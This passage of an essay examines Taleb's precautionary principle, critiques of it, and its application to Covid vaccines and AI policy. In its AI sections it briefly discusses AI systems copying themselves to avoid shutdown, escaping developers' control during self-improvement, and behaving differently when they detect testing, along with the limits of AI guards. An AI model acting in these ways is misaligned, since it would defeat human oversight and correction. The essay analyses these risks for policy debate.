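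Taleb's support for Covid vaccines drew criticism from former admirers. A critic argued in *Nassim Taleb's Works Slam His Own Call For Punishing Spotify* (The Federalist, 2022) that his books give readers good reasons to think critically about the vaccines. A blogger who had agreed with Taleb's caution in early 2020 asked in *The Decline and Fall of Nassim Taleb* (Hennessy's View) whether mRNA vaccines brought at least as much uncertainty as the virus. Taleb's co-author Yaneer Bar-Yam has also favoured vaccination. In November 2025, he posted data that infection causes many times more serious health problems in children than the vaccine does (Bar-Yam, 2025).

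The blogger's question deserves an answer, because Taleb and colleagues treat wide human exposure as a reason to apply the PP to modified crops, and billions of people received Covid vaccines. The best answer is that an mRNA vaccine does not reproduce, so doctors can stop giving it, while the virus multiplies and mutates whatever anyone decides. Manufacturers also ran large human trials before releasing the vaccines, whereas Taleb and colleagues complain that nobody tests modified foods on people before selling them. But if wide exposure is acceptable when the product cannot multiply, corn syrup from a modified plant threatens ruin no more than a vaccine does, and the case against modified crops would have to rest on their spread in the wild.

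Other people invoked precaution against vaccination. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over possible side effects, and Grimes, a researcher at Dublin City University, questions the use of precaution to justify this. A suspension looks cautious if officials count only the side effects, but reckless if they also count the people who catch Covid while waiting for a vaccine.

### Sunstein's objection

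In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the law professor Cass Sunstein made this problem his main argument against strong versions of the principle. Regulation, inaction and everything in between create risks, so a rule that forbids every risky option forbids every option, including doing nothing. Sunstein concludes that such a principle is wrong because "it leads in no direction at all", not because it leads in a bad one.

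Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than forgone benefits, so they fear a new drug's side effects more than the deaths it could have prevented. Many also believe that nature is benign. And they neglect the wider effects of regulation, an error he calls "system neglect". It is close to what Taleb calls naive intervention, except that here the people demanding precaution make the mistake.

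Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. The PP does not apply to everyday risks, and it allows progress by trial and error as long as the errors stay small. They add that people can trust nature's survival record without believing that nature is kind.

The reply answers much of the objection. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein says the strong version of the principle reverses the burden of proof and is not limited to serious or irreversible damage. Taleb and colleagues also reverse the burden of proof but keep the limit, so their rule settles the choice whenever only one option could end in ruin, but not when every option could. They write that the only strategy that matters in such cases is to make sure that ruin is not a possible outcome, but sometimes no available option does that.

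Read replies differently. He accepts that precaution applies to inaction as well as action, and asks what is precautionary "on balance". He refuses to choose between modified crops and heavy pesticide use, or between climate change and economic collapse, and tells people to look for a safer third option. That is good advice when such an option exists and there is time to find it. But in an outbreak that doubles every few days, searching for one is itself a form of inaction. Deciding what is safer on balance also requires comparing risks, as Sunstein wanted.

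### Comparing a remedy with the background risk

Suppose that the background risk, the chance of ruin if nobody acts, is 2%. A remedy would halve it to 1% but add an independent risk r of its own. The total risk with the remedy is

1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − r).

If r is 0.5%, the total is about 1.5%, and the remedy makes ruin less likely. If r is 1.5%, the total is about 2.5%, and people would be safer without the remedy. The two options are equally dangerous when r is about 1.01%. A government would have to know whether r is above or below that value, but Taleb and colleagues say that some systemic risks "will remain inherently unknown".

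They could answer that ignorance is itself a reason against the remedy. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that r is only 0.2% and a one in ten chance that it is 10%. The remedy will probably help, but the average value of r is 1.18%, mostly because of the small chance that it is 10%. The total risk therefore rises to about 2.2%.

But the same reasoning applies to the background risk. Suppose there is also a one in ten chance that the background risk is really 20% instead of 2%, and that the remedy would still halve it. The average risk of doing nothing is then 3.8%, compared with about 3.1% with the remedy. Doubt about the present danger is therefore a reason to act, and the skeptical argument from doubt about the remedy favours inaction only if people know more about the danger than about the remedy.

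Repeated exposure can also favour the remedy. If the 2% risk recurs every year, the chance of ruin over ten years is about 18%. A remedy that carries a one-time 1.5% risk and then halves the annual risk lowers the ten-year total to about 11%, although it would be a bad choice over a single year. Taleb and colleagues use repeated exposure to argue against new dangers, but it equally supports removing old ones, even at some risk.

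### Who chooses the baseline

Humanity's survival record supports inaction only where the background risk is natural, which is no longer the case in a world with mass air travel, intensive farming and rising carbon dioxide. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb warn that growing transport is bringing humanity close to conditions in which extinction becomes certain.

Taleb and colleagues therefore cannot use the present state of affairs as their baseline, and mostly they do not. They treat emissions as the disturbance even though the modern economy depends on them. This partly answers Sunstein, who suspects that precaution merely protects whatever people are used to. But it does not settle how far back the baseline should be. A farmer who gives up an insect-resistant crop may return to spraying insecticide, which is also a recent practice. Whether banning the crop removes a danger or brings one back depends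 on whether the baseline is a farm in 1990 or in 1890.

The choice of baseline matters because it determines who has to prove safety, and that side will usually lose when evidence is scarce. An oil company and an island state would choose different baselines for the atmosphere to suit their own interests. Read wants citizens as well as elites to debate how to apply the principle. Taleb and colleagues assign the duty of avoiding catastrophe to policy makers, although Taleb distrusts their interventions.

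## How the AI debate uses the two arguments

Taleb discussed AI with Walker in September 2024 and declined to apply the precautionary principle to it. Walker had asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and build successively better systems. Taleb called a takeover by robots "a stretch of the imagination". He would accept constraints if AI did learn to improve itself, but said "You can't put constraints ahead of time on research". He also found it strange that people who had missed the danger of genetically modified crops were now "obsessing over AI".

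### What Taleb and Read think AI can do

Taleb told Walker that a robot cannot climb stairs and that anyone can shut down a computer, but neither point is strong. Some robots could already climb stairs in 2024, and a program that can persuade or pay people to act for it does not need a body. Shutting down a computer works only if someone knows which one to shut down, and programs can copy themselves to other machines, as computer worms have done since the 1980s.

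"Once AI starts multiplying, let me know," Taleb said later in the interview. Multiplication also separates a modified seed from a nuclear reactor in the 2014 paper, and software is easier to copy than a seed. Easy copying makes it hard to dismiss AI as a local risk, though it doesn't prove that an AI system would do harm, any more than a gene's spread proves that the gene would.

Taleb also expected little original thought from chatbots, because they repeat what seems plausible to most people. He had asked ChatGPT whom a diplomat called Carathéodory represented at the Congress of Berlin. ChatGPT identified him as the Greek foreign minister, which is plausible because the name is Greek, but Carathéodory represented the Ottoman Empire.

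Taleb's more recent warnings concern investors. According to asiae.co.kr's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*, he told Bloomberg in February 2026 that the rise in AI shares depended on too few companies and that software firms could go bankrupt. The OECD's AI incident monitor recorded the warning as a possible economic harm in *Nassim Taleb Warns of Potential Market Crash and Bankruptcies* (2026). According to InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026), he also said that the pioneers of a technology rarely profit from it. Apple helped to create the personal computer market and later came close to bankruptcy. A crash in AI shares could spread through the financial system, but it would not count as ruin because the world would recover.

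Rupert Read, the philosopher among Taleb's 2014 co-authors, also doubts that anyone will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. But in *What is to be done?* he describes "the insanity of a world in which AI is largely unregulated". He thinks AI is dangerous partly because it is not intelligent. In his view, it has less purpose of its own than an amoeba, but it can speed up disinformation, accidental nuclear war, financial collapse and the design of dangerous organisms. He worries less about AI deciding to do harm than about the people who gain money and power from it.

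Read's argument does not depend on recursive self-improvement, so Taleb's doubts about autonomous machines do not weaken it. But the argument must still link AI to ruin, and only some of Read's examples do. An engineered pandemic might lead to ruin. Read also fears slow damage to human relationships, which is serious, but a society could notice it and change course.

### Waiting for proof of self-improvement

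Taleb would constrain AI only after it showed it could automate AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, find that the evidence for this depends on the kind of task. Most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks where success is easy to check, and AI systems have improved rapidly at these.

AI agents perform much worse on open-ended research. When Kapoor and colleagues tested them on it, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the agents' papers. A researcher has to find a question worth asking and recognise which results matter, and both skills are hard to score automatically. Taleb could fairly say that his condition remains unmet.

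But Taleb and colleagues set no such condition in 2014. They asked for near-certainty of safety wherever people suspect a risk of ruin, and they did not ask critics of modified crops to demonstrate a catastrophe first. AI's rapid progress on the checkable tasks is better evidence of a route to disaster than anything they offered about corn. Whether the standard is mere suspicion or proof, it should be the same for AI as for crops.

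Taleb's best defence is his distinction between research and release, but it fits self-improving AI less well than it fits crops. A crop scientist can finish an experiment without planting a field, whereas a self-improving AI would become more capable during the research itself. If it escaped its developers' control, it might do so before anyone decided to release it, so precautions have to begin before the experiment, as they do with dangerous viruses.

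Delay also matters more when progress is fast. If AI systems became twice as efficient at research every three months, they would be sixteen times as efficient after a year. A government that waited for proof and then took a year to pass a law would be regulating a very different system from the one that had alarmed it. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb reasoned this way about Covid-19, but the virus was already multiplying, whereas this growth in AI is hypothetical.

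Taleb's own work gives another reason not to count on a warning. In *The Black Swan*, he describes a Stone Age thinker who has to predict the future for the tribe's chief planner, and who must therefore foresee the wheel. Anyone who could describe the wheel well enough to predict it would already know how to build one. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2026) quotes this passage alongside a claim by the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who calls self-improving AI "purely speculative" because nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to build something smarter than people. Häggström objects that people could have said the same of many inventions shortly before they appeared, so not knowing how to build something is poor evidence that nobody will find a way.

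### The case from ruin

Häggström quotes Taleb, though not on precaution. Others in the AI debate make arguments with the same form as the 2014 paper's. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said in a 2025 interview that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the race between AI companies to Russian roulette, an image Taleb and his co-authors had used for genetically modified crops. Taleb calls a disaster ruin when it is irreversible, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

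Bengio's conclusion does not depend on the doubtful claim that ruin is infinitely bad. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who now die worldwide in a year. Few projects could justify that, even without counting the future generations who would never live. Treating the harm as finite also avoids the paradoxes of the infinite version, since a one-in-a-trillion risk would amount to less than one expected death among people now alive. The weakness of the finite argument is that it requires a defense of the 1% estimate.

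In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy place the burden of proof on developers. This is the central demand of the 2014 precautionary principle, and it means critics don't have to estimate the risk. It also makes the outcome depend on the standard of proof. No developer could show with near-certainty that a system more capable than its testers is safe, so requiring near-certainty would amount to a ban.

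Some campaigners call for an outright ban. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot", which is the opposite of Taleb's advice to Walker. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in the AI company Anthropic, goes further and says of AI training, "that process needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). A ban on superintelligence would not affect existing products, but a halt to training would also stop many systems that nobody suspects of threatening ruin, unless governments could tell in advance which ones were safe.

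### The case from harmful intervention

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress. He blames it for holding back nuclear power and argues that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents the best outcomes. He would let people experiment and correct problems as they arise.

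Andreessen and Thierer both warn about iatrogenics, but the harm they fear comes from regulators rather than doctors. The warning is sound against loose versions of the precautionary principle, because the people who die for lack of a new medicine are hard to see. It has less force against the 2014 version. Taleb and his co-authors exempt small amounts of nuclear power, which removes Andreessen's main example, and they share Thierer's faith in trial and error where errors stay local. Thierer's method fails only if the first serious error leaves no chance to try again.

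In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026), the writer Michael Lind would rather use existing laws, with modifications, than create a new system of AI regulation. He notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, a former competition regulator who usually disagrees with Trump, had both just endorsed this approach. Lind argues that "There is no 'one' AI", only a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and defence. On that view, each harm is local and the regulator for that field can deal with it.

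Lind is right about most everyday harms. A hospital's faulty diagnostic program is a problem for medical regulators. But the same underlying model may serve hospitals, banks and armies, so one flaw could appear in all of them at once. Courts also act mainly after an injury, so they could offer no remedy for human extinction. The comparison with Covid would not persuade Taleb, who thought governments had reacted too slowly at the start of the pandemic.

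The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, raise a subtler worry, that safety measures could themselves make disaster worse. They compare AI development to a climb. Good equipment lets a climber go higher, so if a fall is bound to come, the equipment makes it deadlier. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI systems will eventually fail.
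2. A more powerful system does more harm when it fails.
3. Safety measures let systems grow more powerful before they fail.

Suppose the harm an AI system does when it fails is the square of its power. A system that fails at a power of 2 does harm of 4. If safety researchers prevent failure for years, but the system then fails at a power of 4, the harm is 16, four times as much.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. If safety work can prevent the failure, or make it unlikely enough, the climber may be better off with the equipment. Small failures might also teach developers how to avoid a large one. The philosophers consider such replies but doubt that they are reliable. Even if they are right, their argument counts only against measures that help development continue. It gives no reason to oppose a limit on how far development may go, and it may be a reason to want one.

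### Bostrom's risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, disputes the comparison with Russian roulette. He thinks developing superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, but does not present this as the only moral view that matters.

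Suppose that the average person has 40 years left, and that a person who survives the arrival of superintelligence would live another 1,400 years. If p is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40.

The inequality holds for any p below about 97%. This applies the severity rule to all of humanity, treating it as the very sick patient. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only ten years to the 40, the acceptable risk would fall to 20%.

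Bostrom accepts some delay because waiting may make superintelligence safer. In many of his models, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay is worthwhile for existing people if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

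Someone who argues from ruin can reply that ageing kills every person but does not threaten humanity, because it does not spread from one person to another and new generations replace the old. In Taleb's terms it is a local harm, and using superintelligence to cure it would risk ruin for a local benefit, which is the mistake he sees in golden rice. They can also reply that a surgical patient can refuse the operation, whereas an AI company would put billions of people at risk without their consent.

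Bostrom could answer that people who die of cancer gain nothing from the survival of the species and have not agreed to a delay either. That is a fair answer on consent, but the dispute over survival depends on whether the loss of all future generations counts as a harm. If it does, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and the tolerable risk is much smaller than 97%.

### Sorting the policies

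Under the test in Section XI of the 2014 paper, removing a source of harm is preferable to adding a remedy. The main AI proposals differ in how well they meet this test.

| Policy | Removes the source of harm? | Could add a systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Yes, if it works | Yes, depending on enforcement |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | No, but slows it | Probably very little |
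| Outside testing | Only if someone can act on the results | Probably very little |
| AI that defends against AI | Sometimes | Yes |
| Resilience | No, but can contain the harm | Usually not |

A ban fits the test best, because it stops a recent addition before anyone depends on it. It would still require governments to add something, such as inspectors with access to data centres around the world. If one country or company cheated, the ban might hand superintelligence to whoever cared least about safety. A ban would also leave in place existing risks that AI could have reduced, such as natural pandemics. These are reasons to compare risks, which the approach in the 2014 paper is meant to avoid.

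Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause and prefers to regulate the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. This is a sensible objection to applying the formula for repeated exposure with a constant p. But it doesn't show that the odds of disaster are falling, since competition can push developers towards worse choices as easily as better ones.

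Amodei proposes that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and says that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally. Taleb's case for speed limits on roads applies here if each AI system helps to build a stronger one. Unlike a ban, the wait ends after a fixed period, even if no one has shown that the next step is safe.

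The loss of life from a 90-day wait looks modest even by Bostrom's standard. About 0.2% of the world's population dies in 90 days, so a single wait would be worthwhile for existing people if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.2 percentage points. The true loss is probably smaller. Kapoor and colleagues point out that clinical trials, not drug discovery, may limit how quickly new treatments become available, in which case superintelligence would not start saving everyone immediately. Repeated waits would lose more lives, and would need to keep reducing the risk to be worthwhile.

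Amodei's plan also includes testing by outsiders and government power to block risky training. A company under pressure may ignore test results alone, but the power to block training would put some of the burden of proof on developers. The heart trial of encainide and flecainide is a good argument for independent tests, but its investigators could count deaths and stop the trial. An AI test has to detect a danger before it kills anyone, and a capable system might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

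Some AI built to defend against AI finds and repairs software flaws, which removes weaknesses that an attacker could use. Other defensive AI has authority to watch AI systems and act against them, which makes it an added remedy with wide reach, the kind most suspect under Section XI. Suppose an AI system and its AI guard each have a one in 100 chance of a dangerous fault. If the faults are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. If the same training method causes both faults, they fail together once in 100 cases, so the guard increases confidence without adding protection.

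Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on every developer behaving well. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences. The position builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, rather than a separate species. They argue that institutions limit how fast any technology can change society, and complain that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share the industry's belief that capability alone will decide what happens.

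A hospital that can work without its computers, or a power grid that engineers can divide into sections, would help against many dangers besides AI, so it would be useful even if forecasts of superintelligence prove wrong. Such measures work as barriers, which are acceptable under Section XI, and a mistake in one hospital's backup plan would affect only that hospital. But they cannot help people recover from extinction, so relying on resilience alone means assuming that the worst AI failure will leave survivors. Kapoor and colleagues do not rely on it alone, and they accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time".
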